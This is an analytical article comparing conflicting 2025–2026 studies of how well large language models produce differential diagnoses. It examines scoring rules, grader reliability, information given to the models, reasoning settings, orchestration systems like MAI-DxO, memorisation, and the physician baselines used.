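Counting the dangerous conditions separately is a better way to address the concern about fatal omissions. Brodeur and colleagues did this in the Science study, and their result comes closest to a direct measurement. An earlier study had identified the cannot-miss diagnoses for 18 of the 20 NEJM Healer cases, and three internal medicine physicians had verified them. According to the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview only the triage information for each case and counted how many of these diagnoses it listed.

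o1-preview named a median of 92% of the dangerous conditions per case, but in roughly a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. It was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The comparison used 18 answers from attendings and 16 from residents, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction, and it does not establish that the model and the doctors were equally safe.

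Since the median of the 18 scores was below 1, at least nine of them were below 1, so o1-preview left out at least one cannot-miss diagnosis in at least half of the cases. If you applied an all-or-nothing rule to those diagnoses alone, this model, from the study that reported AI beating doctors, would have a failure rate of 50% or more.

These omissions hardly affected o1-preview's marks for reasoning. It got full marks on the R-IDEA scale for 78 of its 80 answers to the Healer cases, which included the triage answers. At least seven triage lists that omitted a dangerous condition therefore got full marks, even if both of the imperfect answers were also lists with this fault.

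This is the result in the Science study that best supports Rao and colleagues' concern. It shows that a model's differentials can be excellent by one standard and incomplete by another, though it does not show that the model was worse than doctors.

### Who did the grading

Medical students graded the answers in the MGB study, and attending physicians graded those in the Science study. The physicians' greater experience doesn't clearly make the Science study's grading better, because the two tasks differed. The students matched answers to a fixed key, which takes care more than experience. The physicians had to decide whether a diagnosis was "very close" to the truth, which sometimes takes clinical judgement.

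In the group's 2023 study, Rao and colleagues found no discrepancies between the two scorers, who entered ChatGPT's answers into the MSD Manual's web pages. This suggests the matching is fairly mechanical.

The strict rule does increase the effect of a student's grading mistakes. Suppose a student wrongly rejects 2% of correct choices, perhaps because the model wrote "acute coronary syndrome" where the answer key had "heart attack". With partial credit, a perfect model would lose 2 points. Under the strict rule, with six choices per question, it would fail 11% of questions. But grading errors can't explain an 80% failure rate, because the students would have had to misjudge nearly a quarter of all choices to fail a perfect model that often.

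In the Science study, Brodeur and colleagues report that two physicians gave the same Bond score to 84% of the lists for the journal cases, with a kappa of 0.66. For the emergency patients, agreement was 54%, with a kappa of 0.51. Graders may have agreed less often on the emergency patients because they had to work out the true diagnosis from the patient's record, whereas a journal case comes with a confirmed answer.

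The low agreement figure for the emergency lists probably exaggerates the problem. The graders counted as disagreeing if one gave a list a 4 and the other a 5, but the published results count both scores as correct. A disagreement could affect the results only if one score counted as correct and the other didn't, and the graders discussed their differences before settling on a score.

The emergency graders rarely knew whose list they were marking, a safeguard the journal-case graders lacked. The journal-case graders, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, co-wrote the study and marked only o1-preview's lists. Earlier graders had marked the doctors' lists. If Kanjee and Rodman were slightly more generous than those graders about what counted as close, the model would have gained an advantage unrelated to its answers.

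Microsoft's doctors rarely disagreed with its LLM Judge, partly because Nori and colleagues had it decide whether two names referred to the same disease, which is easier than deciding whether a list of possible diagnoses is complete.

### The lack of a standard

Mickael Tordjman, a researcher at New York's Icahn School of Medicine who works on AI for medical scans, told IEEE Spectrum that there is "no perfect way to evaluate LLMs in clinical reasoning". According to AI Nexus Daily's repost, researchers have not agreed on a scoring standard. Tordjman said work on one was still in progress.

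Most researchers have avoided the problem by not scoring the differential. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, found that 21 of 30 studies used the frequency of correct diagnoses as their main measure. The best model's accuracy ranged from 25% in one study to 97.8% in another. Scoring can't be the only reason for the wide range, since the studies covered different specialties and tasks, but it makes the figures hard to compare.

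Researchers don't even agree on how to score a single answer. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, published in July 2026, counted only exact matches, so it marked a narrower subtype of the right disease as wrong. Under Microsoft's rubric, a more specific version of the right disease gets a 5. The orthopaedic paper acknowledges that its rule may underestimate how useful both LLMs and doctors are, since naming the right family of diseases can be enough to get a patient to a specialist or a genetic test.

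*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, from September 2026, argues that researchers need to measure how strongly the facts of the case support the conditions on a list, as well as check whether the list includes the final diagnosis. Such a measure could identify a generic list, such as a card on the emergency department wall that would name the same five conditions for every patient. As the title indicates, the paper's approach relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a piece of text. Its weakness is that a rare disease can be the right diagnosis even when the model assigns it a low probability.

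### What would happen if the studies swapped rules

The MGB study's answers would score much better under the Science study's rule. If the models made about 75% of their choices correctly, and the true diagnosis was no harder to choose than the other conditions, it would be on about 75% of their lists. The real figure might well be higher, because the vignettes are classic presentations of disease and the true diagnosis is often one of the more obvious possibilities. In the emergency test, o1 included the true diagnosis or something very close to it for 67% of patients at triage.

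This is a rough estimate, and the two sets of cases are too different for the percentages to show which models were better. But Rao's team could check the estimate with the answers they already have, by looking for each case's final diagnosis on the lists the models wrote at the start. If it appeared on most of them, the 80% failure rate would no longer conflict with the emergency results.

The Science study's lists would score much worse under the MGB rule. At least half of o1-preview's triage lists for the Healer cases were missing a dangerous condition, and a full answer key would also include less dangerous ones. The emergency lists were limited to five entries, so o1 and both doctors would have failed every case with a longer key.

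Differences in scoring can therefore explain most of the gap between "fails 80% of the time" and "beats doctors". But the MGB models also scored 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses, and scoring differences can't explain that because both scores allowed partial credit.

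## Whether having less information explains the failures

The usual explanation for those 21 points is that LLMs do well with complete information and badly without it. In the Mass General Brigham press release, Arya Rao said the models struggle early in a case "when there isn't much information". Succi added that AI can support doctors "provided all the relevant data is available". The idea is plausible, since a sparse file fits dozens of diseases and a complete one may narrow them to one.

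The evidence is against the idea that the models in the MGB study had less information than the AI that beat doctors. It is also against the idea that scarce information hurts LLMs' performance more than doctors'. Both would need to be true for a lack of information to explain why the April studies disagree.

### What each AI had to go on

The MSD Manual is called the Merck Manual in the United States, and its practice cases are online, so anyone can check what comes before the differential question. In Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man*, a man visits his doctor about pressure in the middle of his chest. It began two months ago, comes on with exertion such as shovelling snow, lasts 10 to 15 minutes and stops when he rests. It doesn't spread, and he has no breathlessness, nausea or sweating.

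The reader then learns his other symptoms, his past illnesses and the results of a full physical examination. In the Merck Manuals case, his blood pressure is 162/86, his lungs are clear, his pulses are equal on both sides and pressing on his chest doesn't hurt. The question of which conditions "cannot be excluded at this time" appears only after these details, and the first test result comes two steps later.

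Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in 74-Yr-Old Man* follows the same order. These two cases may not have been among the 29 in the MGB study, but Rao and colleagues write that they presented each case exactly as the manual does. The models therefore probably had a full history and examination before writing any differential diagnosis.

| Test | What the AI had before its first scored answer | What it had to produce |
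|---|---|---|
| MGB study | History, other symptoms, past illnesses and examination, but no test results | Every condition not yet ruled out |
| Science study, emergency patients at triage | Age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis, urgency score, means of arrival | Up to five diagnoses |
| Science study, NEJM Healer cases | The triage presentation | A ranked differential with reasons |
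| Science study, journal (CPC) cases | A detailed case presentation, often with test results | A ranked differential |
| Microsoft's benchmark | Two or three sentences, plus whatever it then asked for | One final diagnosis |
| AMIE at the Boston clinic | The patient's typed answers to its questions | Up to seven diagnoses |

If the hypothetical man with chest pain had been in the MGB study, the models would have started after the doctor had listened to his lungs and measured his blood pressure in both arms. In the emergency experiment, o1 would have started with the triage nurse's note. So o1 had less information at its first attempt than the MGB models, which supposedly failed because they had too little.

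The difference in information is a little smaller than it looks in the table. A nurse's presumptive diagnosis and urgency score are short, but they give a trained person's judgement of a patient she has seen, which the MSD case lacks. Microsoft's openings can also be more useful than their length suggests. The one about the man in Argentina includes findings from his scans and a blood test, while the MSD models had no such results at the differential stage.

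### Whether scores rise and fall with information

In the MGB study, accuracy didn't closely track how much information the models had. In the 62-year-old's case, the treatment question comes after the diagnosis, when the model has all the information. Yet across the study, accuracy was about 8 points lower on management than on final diagnosis. It was 8 points higher on choosing tests than on differentials, although some questions about tests come only a little later in a case. The type of question clearly matters, but the study can't separate its effect from that of information because both change from stage to stage.

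As further evidence, the press release says most of the models did better when they had lab results and imaging as well as text. The paper doesn't support this, because most of the models that could read images showed no clear difference, and nobody gave a model the same question with and without the scan.

A fairer test would give AI and doctors the same question about the same patients as information accumulates. The emergency experiment did that, and o1's lead over the two attending physicians was widest at triage. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at triage and after the emergency physician's assessment, but not at admission. o1 did worse with less information, but the doctors' performance fell more. Since having less information hurt both, it can't explain why AI would do badly where doctors do well.

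This result doesn't show that o1 would have passed the MGB study's differential questions. The emergency graders looked for the disease the patient turned out to have. The 62-year-old in the Merck Manuals case turns out to have angina, pain from a temporary shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A chatbot could probably name that from the first paragraph, since pain that comes with exertion and goes with rest is the textbook description. But to answer the differential question, it has to judge whether his history and examination are enough to rule out each of the other conditions listed.

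Deciding whether to keep a diagnosis on the list means judging how much evidence is enough. Given the same facts, a cautious doctor might keep acid reflux because the man first took the pain for indigestion, while another might drop it because the pain follows exertion so reliably. If LLMs judge this differently from the MSD Manual's experts, they will fail the question however much information they have about the patient.

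The Healer cases suggest that including cannot-miss diagnoses and finding the true diagnosis can be very different tasks. o1-preview often left out a cannot-miss diagnosis at triage, although its successor was good at finding the true diagnosis in real patients at the same stage.

allenlimd, the physician who criticised the Science study, explains the triage result by contrasting enumeration with reasoning. On this reading, a bare triage note leaves many conditions open and rewards whoever can call the most to mind, which suits an LLM. With the full workup, the reader has to weigh evidence, and the lead shrinks. "Same patients, same model, same physicians; only the information changes," allenlimd writes.

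If so, the MGB study's explanation is nearly backwards, because LLMs would be strongest at listing possibilities and weaker at choosing between them. The experiment gives this theory limited support. Each list could include only five diagnoses, which reduces the value of recalling many. The physicians may also have caught up at admission because the record by then contained other doctors' conclusions.

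### Being given findings and having to ask for them

In the MGB study and the emergency experiment, someone else had already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. Succi told Medical Economics that a doctor needs a differential "to inform what information gets collected". In his study, the differential didn't affect what information the model received, so a model that left dissection out of its differential would still get the next set of findings.

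In Microsoft's benchmark, the information a test-taker gets depends on what it requests, because the Gatekeeper releases nothing else. Nori and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models on it as well as their own system. Models that ordered few tests got 30–50% of the cases right, while those that ordered many got 70–79%, at roughly $4,000 to $7,900 per case. They think the weaker models considered too few diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one.

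This supports Succi's argument that a narrow differential causes problems later, but it is only a correlation. A stronger model probably orders better tests and also interprets the results better, and it is hard to tell from the benchmark which of these raised its score.

Nori and colleagues avoided this problem by running MAI-DxO on o3 throughout and varying what it could ask for. In "instant answer" mode, it has to name a disease from the opening two or three sentences of the case. In "question only" mode, it can ask questions but can't order tests. These results would show most directly how well an LLM diagnoses with very little information, but the paper gives them only as points on a graph, without percentages. According to the text, accuracy fell further as the budget shrank.

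Among the versions that could order tests, removing the budget raised costs by about $2,300 per patient and accuracy by only two percentage points. Past a certain point, more information hardly helped, at least when the system had chosen the earlier tests well.

One case shows how much a single question can matter. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser and become intoxicated. Off-the-shelf o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility of toxic exposure in the hospital early on, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test was consistent with this, and the case cost $795.

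Both versions had the same opening and could have asked the same question. o3 lacked information because it didn't ask for it, which is a different problem from being unable to reason without it. Nori and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, though, so it doesn't show how often off-the-shelf models make this mistake.

The researchers also tested whether it helps to see each answer before asking for the next. On the 56 most recent cases, MAI-DxO was equally accurate whether it requested information one item at a time or in batches. Going one at a time cut the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991, evidently because the system used early results to avoid unnecessary tests.

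Other studies in which the AI had to ask for information had mixed results. AMIE did well with the patients at the Boston clinic, while the models that Braitsch and colleagues tested on blood cancers mostly failed to recover from a poor start. Rare cancers are much harder to diagnose than the complaints people take to an urgent care appointment, so the difference in results may be due more to the patients than to the AI.

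### Do the models settle on an answer too early?

Rao and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, premature closure, which concerns how the models get from one stage to the next. The study's scores provide little evidence about it, because a list missing one condition is marked as a failure, just like a list of only one disease. The average failed answer was mostly right.

The later answers also count against the idea that models got stuck. Suppose each case had one differential question and one final-diagnosis question. If a model failed 80% of the differentials and 40% of the final diagnoses, then in at least 40% of cases it failed the differential but got the final diagnosis right. If it failed only 9% of the final diagnoses, that figure rises to at least 71%. In those cases, the model either had the right disease among its early candidates or switched to it when the results came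 in.

A supporter of the closure theory could reply that the models had settled early on a disease that happened to be right. That's possible, and the researchers could check by comparing each model's early list with its final answer, since they kept both. If a model kept a wrong first choice despite contrary results, that would be good evidence of closure, whereas a long, sensible list that failed over one minor condition would be evidence against it.

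Script concordance tests are more direct evidence, because they measure how a model reacts to a new fact. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint from Liam McCoy's team, compared four LLMs with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, at 63.6%, and o1-preview got 58.5%. The models matched or beat students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

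McCoy, Brodeur and Buckley worked on both this research and the Science study, in which o1-preview got almost perfect marks for written reasoning. The same model can therefore explain its reasoning very well in writing and still misjudge how much one finding should matter. The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 67.8% in the published version, the highest of any model but below expert clinicians.

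The typical mistake was to give extreme ratings too often, which isn't the same as premature closure. If the man with chest pain has a slightly raised troponin, a model that overreacts might drop dissection from its list in favour of a heart attack, then put it back when the scan shows a tear, whereas a model that had closed on a heart attack would discount the scan. Overreacting can lead to closure if the model stops considering other diagnoses after the troponin result, but testing one fact at a time won't show whether this happens.

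According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concludes that LLMs both overrate trivial details and fail to update their conclusions when a patient's information changes. He adds that some of the training meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the script concordance test to follow emergency patients from one finding to the next. A later version added newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emergency physician wrote each of the 194 cases from a real patient's notes and listed three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model received a new finding, rated how much it changed the likelihood of a diagnosis on a scale from −2 to +2, and ranked the list again.

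Seven of the eight models had a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of between 0.65 and 0.69 against the doctors' agreed ratings. The eighth, Microsoft's small Phi-4, scored 0.54. This is reasonable agreement, given that two emergency physicians working separately chose exactly the same rating only 53% of the time. But the models did worse at putting the whole list in order. By the end of a case, the rank correlation between the two doctors was 0.77, while the models' correlation with the doctors' consensus ranged from 0.44 to 0.63.

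All the models became less accurate as evidence accumulated within a case. If LLMs only needed more information, they would have become more accurate. Mehandru and colleagues think early mistakes in the ranking carried over into later steps, which would be close to what Rao and colleagues describe.

Another of their results makes me​chanical carry-over a less convincing explanation. They also gave each model all the evidence at once and asked it to pick the diagnosis, so there was no earlier ranking to mislead it. Seven of the eight models did worse this way:

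| Model | All evidence at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| o4-mini | 58.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.2% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 | 53.1% | 49.5% |

With 194 cases, the two-point differences for the Claude models could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's 14-point difference is hard to explain that way. Working through cases in stages seems to have helped more than it hurt. The later findings may have been harder to interpret, or the models may have given them too much weight.

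The models also differed in how often a finding changed their assessment. Across 787 items, Claude 4.5 Thinking gave 737 ratings other than zero, meaning the finding changed its assessment, while GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 323. Their agreement with the doctors was nevertheless similar, at 0.65 and 0.68 respectively. General claims that LLMs overreact or stick to their first idea therefore don't account for the considerable variation between models.

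A doctor's notes on why each new finding mattered helped most. In one note, the doctor explained that a fast heartbeat is nonspecific because it can also come from fever or dehydration. GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% with the note for the current step, and to 88% when it also had all the earlier notes. The notes added no new facts about the patient, so Mehandru and colleagues suspect that the failures come more from trouble weighing evidence than from a lack of medical knowledge. They concede that a note can also point the model to the right diagnosis.

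The treating doctors' assessments may have helped o1 in a similar way, since Brodeur and colleagues included them in the later records. The emergency experiment therefore can't show how much the extra findings helped by themselves.

A model can also take poor steps and still get the final answer right. Mehandru and colleagues show a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right diagnosis after moving in the opposite direction from the doctors on an earlier finding. In a hospital, that might have caused an unnecessary test or a delay, the kind of harm Succi worries about.

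An AI can also lose or change a doctor's expressions of uncertainty when it rewrites their notes. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) labelled 9,184 such expressions in 1,200 clinical documents on a five-level scale, then tested whether three LLMs preserved them. The models often kept the original wording less than half the time, and they had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels. The study tested how the models handle text, so it doesn't show that they would be overconfident when diagnosing a patient. But an emergency doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" is telling the ward to keep looking, and a summary that drops "possible" could lead the next doctor to stop.

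## Whether the models and their set-up explain the difference

Only some of the successful studies tested something more advanced than the ordinary chatbots in the MGB study. The special software behind Microsoft's and Google's headline results roughly fits that description. In the Science study, however, Brodeur and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 without an orchestrator. Rao and colleagues tested similar models in the MGB study, including o1 and o1-pro, a version that uses more computing for each answer.

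### The same models on both sides

According to Hall, all 21 models in the MGB study failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. That would include o1, which in another study found the right diagnosis for more emergency patients than either of two attending physicians, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between those two results.

Both teams used o1, but Rao's typed its cases into a web chat, while Brodeur's sent patient records through a private connection on Microsoft's cloud service. A company can add its own instructions to a web chat, so o1 may have behaved slightly differently in the two studies. This is unlikely to explain why it beat doctors in one study and failed four questions out of five in the other.

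GPT-4o is an even clearer example, because it was among the weakest models in the MGB study. In the preprint of the Science study, Brodeur and colleagues report that it outperformed both doctors on the emergency cases. Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4o by itself solved 49.3% of the cases in Microsoft's benchmark, while the best of their 21 doctors solved 41%. Its tests also cost slightly less on average than the doctors' did.

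*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, published in May 2026, tested GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, three more of the models in the MGB study. It rated differential diagnoses for 154 emergency cases on a five-point scale. All three models got top marks far more often than the comparison group, who were apparently junior emergency doctors.

| Model from the MGB study | Result elsewhere | Comparison group |
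|---|---|---|
| o1 | Diagnosis on the list for 67% of emergency patients at triage | 55% and 50% |
| GPT-4o | Solved 49% of Microsoft's cases | 20% on average |
| GPT-4o | Top marks for 73% of emergency differentials | 41% |
| Grok 3 | Top marks for 80% of emergency differentials | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Top marks for 86% of emergency differentials | 41% |

The last three rows are particularly strong evidence against the idea that weak models caused the MGB failures, because they involve the same task, writing a differential. But the emergency ratings rewarded comprehensive lists, while any list with a wrong entry failed under the MGB rule. A model that writes long lists could easily do well in the emergency ratings and badly under the MGB rule.

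### Did the models reason before they answered?

Rao and colleagues ran the models at their default settings. Where a model had an optional reasoning setting, they left it off "in order to assess the base models only". Most of the 11 models they classed as reasoning models had no such setting to switch off, so this choice could have seriously handicapped only the others.

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 default to medium effort and can't be set to "none". These models include o1, o1-pro, o3-mini and GPT-5. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists "high" as the default reasoning level for the main Gemini 3 models. According to Google's Japanese page *Gemini が考えています*, developers can't disable reasoning on Gemini 3 Pro and can't guarantee that it is off on Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning can't be turned off on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to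 *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig* from GeminiEx, an independent software library. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* describes Grok 4 as a reasoning model whose effort users can't adjust. DeepSeek R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The exceptions are the two Claude models. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as a model that reasons only if the request turns the feature on, and Anthropic offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a standard mode with the feature off. So probably only nine of the 11 models reasoned.

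In the MGB study's comparison of "reasoning" and other models, the reasoning group's higher average includes six runs, out of 33, in which the model probably answered straight away. The label describes how a company built a model and doesn't reliably indicate what the model did during the test. Two of the six models in the top group, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-4.5, seem to have worked without step-by-step reasoning.

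Default settings also change between releases. GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, so under the MGB rule GPT-5 would have run with reasoning and GPT-5.1 without it. Anyone repeating the study would do better to choose each model's settings deliberately and report them.

The Claude models might have scored higher with reasoning on, but perhaps not by much. On the emergency cases that Mehandru and colleagues adapted for *ER-Reason*, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 were only about one point more accurate with reasoning than without it. The models chose a diagnosis from a short list in that test, so the benefit could be larger when a model has to write the whole list. The reasoning setting can't explain why o1's results differed between the two April studies, because o1 used reasoning in both.

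Rao's team also switched off web search. The models couldn't look up guidelines, as a doctor could, but they also couldn't look up the answers, which are online with the MSD cases. For the same reason, Microsoft barred its doctors from using search engines. Brodeur and colleagues don't describe giving o1 search or any other tool, so search doesn't explain the difference between the April studies either.

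### What an orchestrator adds

Microsoft's 304-case benchmark is the best evidence on the effect of orchestration, because Nori and colleagues tested o3 both alone and inside MAI-DxO, their simulated panel of doctors.

| Set-up | Correct | Cases solved | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | 150 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 239 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | 243 | $2,396 |
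| MAI-DxO on o3, without a budget | 81.9% | 249 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | 260 | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 solved 89 more cases. Putting o3 inside the panel solved four more with a budget and ten more without one, but the ten-case gain was not statistically significant. The ensemble's gain of 21 cases was significant, but the ensemble worked through each case several times and o3 alone did so only once, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Combining several runs of o3 alone in the same way would show how much.

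The panel helped weaker models more. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. But 11 points would take GPT-4o only to about 60%, well short of what o3 achieves alone. GPT-4o may have gained more than the average, but using a better model seems to have improved accuracy more than using a better set-up.

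The panel cut o3's costs by 40% without a budget and by almost 70% with one, but it is less clear that this required five simulated doctors. The prompt for the off-the-shelf models included the instruction to "make sure to ask for enough questions and tests" and didn't mention money, so it is unsurprising that o3 ordered freely. Adding a sentence about cost to that prompt might achieve a good part of the saving, and would be easy to test.

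Nori and colleagues also read cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed. They thought o3 tended to anchor on its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. Anchoring resembles the premature closure that Rao and colleagues describe, and the contrast suggests that a developer can reduce it by instructing the model differently. But Nori and colleagues don't say how many such cases there were. The panel without a budget solved only ten more cases than o3 overall, so anchoring can't have made o3 miss many diagnoses that the panel got right, unless the panel missed nearly as many that o3 got right.

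Nobody has published results for MAI-DxO on the MSD questions. If it added the same 11 points, accuracy on differentials would rise from about 75% to 86%. With six independent choices per question, the failure rate under the MGB rule would then fall from 82% to about 60%. Despite that improvement, headlines could still report that AI fails most of the time.

### Had the models seen the cases before?

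Memorisation probably doesn't explain the conflict, because the MGB study's models are more likely to have trained on their cases than the Science study's models are. Anyone can read the MSD cases online, whereas the New England Journal of Medicine keeps its cases behind a paywall (although, as Nori and colleagues point out, some models may have trained on them anyway). The emergency records were private, and o1 beat the doctors on those too.

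o1-preview was about six percentage points less accurate on journal cases published after October 2023, when its training data ended, than on earlier ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points more accurate to 23 points less accurate, so substantial memorisation remains possible. A difference in difficulty between the earlier and later cases could also hide or exaggerate the effect of memorisation.

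In the worst case, if memorisation explains the whole difference, o1-preview's accuracy on unfamiliar cases is the 73.5% it scored on the later cases, not the 78.3% it scored on the full set. That is a correction of about five points, which would not change anyone's view of the study.

Rao and colleagues could not make a similar check because they took all their cases from a public website's January 2025 update. The group had already used cases from the same website in January 2023, so many of the cases have probably been online for years.

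If the models saw the cases in training, inflated scores on final diagnosis might explain some of the 21-point gap between differentials and final diagnosis. A model could more easily retain the name of one disease than an expert's list of six or seven conditions to consider. This is speculation, but a few dozen new cases, written in the same format and kept off the internet, would be enough to test it.

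### Do newer models do better?

None of the models in either April study is current. The Science paper describes o1-preview as superseded and gives o3 as an example of a newer model. OpenAI has since moved on from o3 too, and now uses GPT-6.2 Astra as the example in its guide to reasoning settings. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can't turn off reasoning on either of these, so nobody could test them with it off, as Rao's team probably tested Claude 4.5 Opus.

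In April, Mass General Brigham promoted PrIME-LLM as a standard way for developers and hospitals to assess models as they came out. As of early December, no one appears to have published a rerun of it, or of the MSD cases, on any later model. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), from September, still relies on the original result when it discusses differentials. Other studies have tested somewhat newer models, with mixed results.

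Results from the blood-cancer cases that Braitsch and colleagues used in July support the MGB study. GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 76.3% on diagnosis but only 47.3% on the differential. Mistral 3 Large, which ranked 17 places lower overall, scored 54.2% and 36.9%. GPT-5.2 led by 22 points on diagnosis and by 10 on the differential, so the gap between its two scores was wider.

Two models out of 32 are too few to establish a trend, but the Science study found a similar pattern. On the 70 journal cases that both models attempted, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 and worse on five, but it was not significantly better at listing cannot-miss diagnoses. Models may be improving faster at naming the disease than at listing the alternatives.

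*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of poisoned patients published in June, found nearly the opposite. LLMs and doctors wrote notes for a senior doctor's first ward round. A DeepSeek model averaged 4.98 out of 5 for its differentials, but the doctors scored significantly higher on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 often included the right diagnosis in its differential without choosing it as the main one. The scoring gave credit for listing many diseases and explaining how to tell them apart, which LLMs do fluently. Here, too, how well a model's differentials score may depend more on the grading criteria than on the model.

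*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models with the diagnoses doctors recorded on hospital wards. On one balanced set of cases, the models averaged 3.20 on a five-point scale and the ward diagnoses 2.63. Among the 195 patients for whom every model returned a diagnosis, o3, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast scored within about a quarter of a point of one another on each measure. LLMs did much of the grading, which may have favoured answers written by other LLMs. But the close scores suggest that a hospital's choice among fairly recent models may not matter much for this task.

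Rerunning the MGB study would require only 774 answers from each new model and people to mark them. The rerun would be more useful with a better answer key. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* recommends judging a differential diagnosis on what was known at the time, using a key that identifies acceptable alternatives and dangerous conditions that look similar.

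## Which doctors the AI was compared with

In the MGB study, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and no people, and they write that the study "was not designed to answer human comparison questions". Rerunning it on newer models would still not show whether a doctor could pass it. The claims that AI beats doctors depend on which doctors took part, and many of those doctors were working outside their specialty, without their usual help, or for a different study.

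### The missing doctors in the MGB study

The MGB data allow a comparison between tasks, and the models did worse on differentials than on other types of question. In their conclusion, Rao and colleagues limit the claim to poor performance "relative to other reasoning stages". In the discussion section they go further and contrast the models with clinicians who "preserve uncertainty", but they cite no source for that claim about clinicians.

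To support that claim, they would need to know that doctors don't have the same gap. Doctors might well have it, since a differential question asks for several judgements and a final-diagnosis question usually asks for one. If doctors also scored 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses, the gap would come from the questions. The answer key doesn't show how a doctor would score, because a group of experts wrote it, others reviewed it, and they presumably knew how each case ended.

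Evidence from other studies on whether doctors preserve uncertainty is mixed. In Liam McCoy's script concordance tests, the models gave extreme ratings too often and did not match attending physicians, which supports Rao's view better than anything in the MGB study. But the survey of 553 practitioners reused in the Science study suggests that doctors also overreact to test results, at least when asked for a number. Their median estimate of the chance of cardiac ischaemia after one positive stress test was more than six times what the literature supports.

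A hospital needs a comparison with doctors to decide that an AI's list of possible diagnoses is worse than what its patients get now, but not to decide that a list without aortic dissection is unsafe.

### The "hundreds of physicians" in the Science study

The study's physician baseline is large in total, but the doctors are spread very unevenly across the six experiments. Arjun Manrai told NPR that the model "outperformed our very large physician baseline", and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London praised the study's "many physician baselines" to the Science Media Centre.

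| Experiment | Doctors | Source of their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | 2 internal medicine attendings | Collected for the study |
| Journal (CPC) cases | Clinicians who had answered 101 of the cases | Google's earlier study |
| NEJM Healer cases | 21 attendings and 18 residents | A 2024 comparison with GPT-4 |
| Management cases | 92 doctors, half of them with GPT-4 | An earlier trial |
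| Unpublished cases | 50 doctors, half of them with GPT-4 | An earlier trial |
| Probability estimates | 202 attendings and 290 residents, plus 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | An earlier survey |

Excluding the journal cases, about 490 of the roughly 675 doctors took part in the probability survey, and more than half of those were still in training. o1-preview's results were also most mixed in that survey. Two doctors took part in the emergency experiment, which produced most of the headlines.

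According to Mitchell, each doctor worked through one Healer case in four stages, so the 80 answers from attendings come from about 20 people. One doctor who wrote tersely would lower four scores. This hardly matters for the written reasoning scores, where the gap between o1-preview and the attendings was very large, but it matters more for the cannot-miss diagnoses, where there were already few answers to compare.

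The 50 doctors who attempted the unpublished cases were a more varied group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes them as attendings and residents in internal, family and emergency medicine. Their median score without AI was 74%, which is a share of the available points rather than of correct diagnoses. The final diagnosis earned at most two points, while the three suggested next steps could earn six, and evidence for and against each possibility earned more. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* explains the doctors' scores by saying that they "did not express as comprehensive a series of diagnoses-related reasoning steps". A busy doctor who sees the answer but writes only two lines will do badly on such a test, so it is hard to know how many points the doctors lost for reasoning they did but didn't write down.

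### The objection from emergency medicine

The two doctors in the emergency experiment were internists, but many headlines called them emergency doctors. On The Public's Radio's site, the NPR story that quoted Manrai still has its original headline, *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. NPR later corrected the headline, and the version on Michigan Public's site refers only to "doctors".

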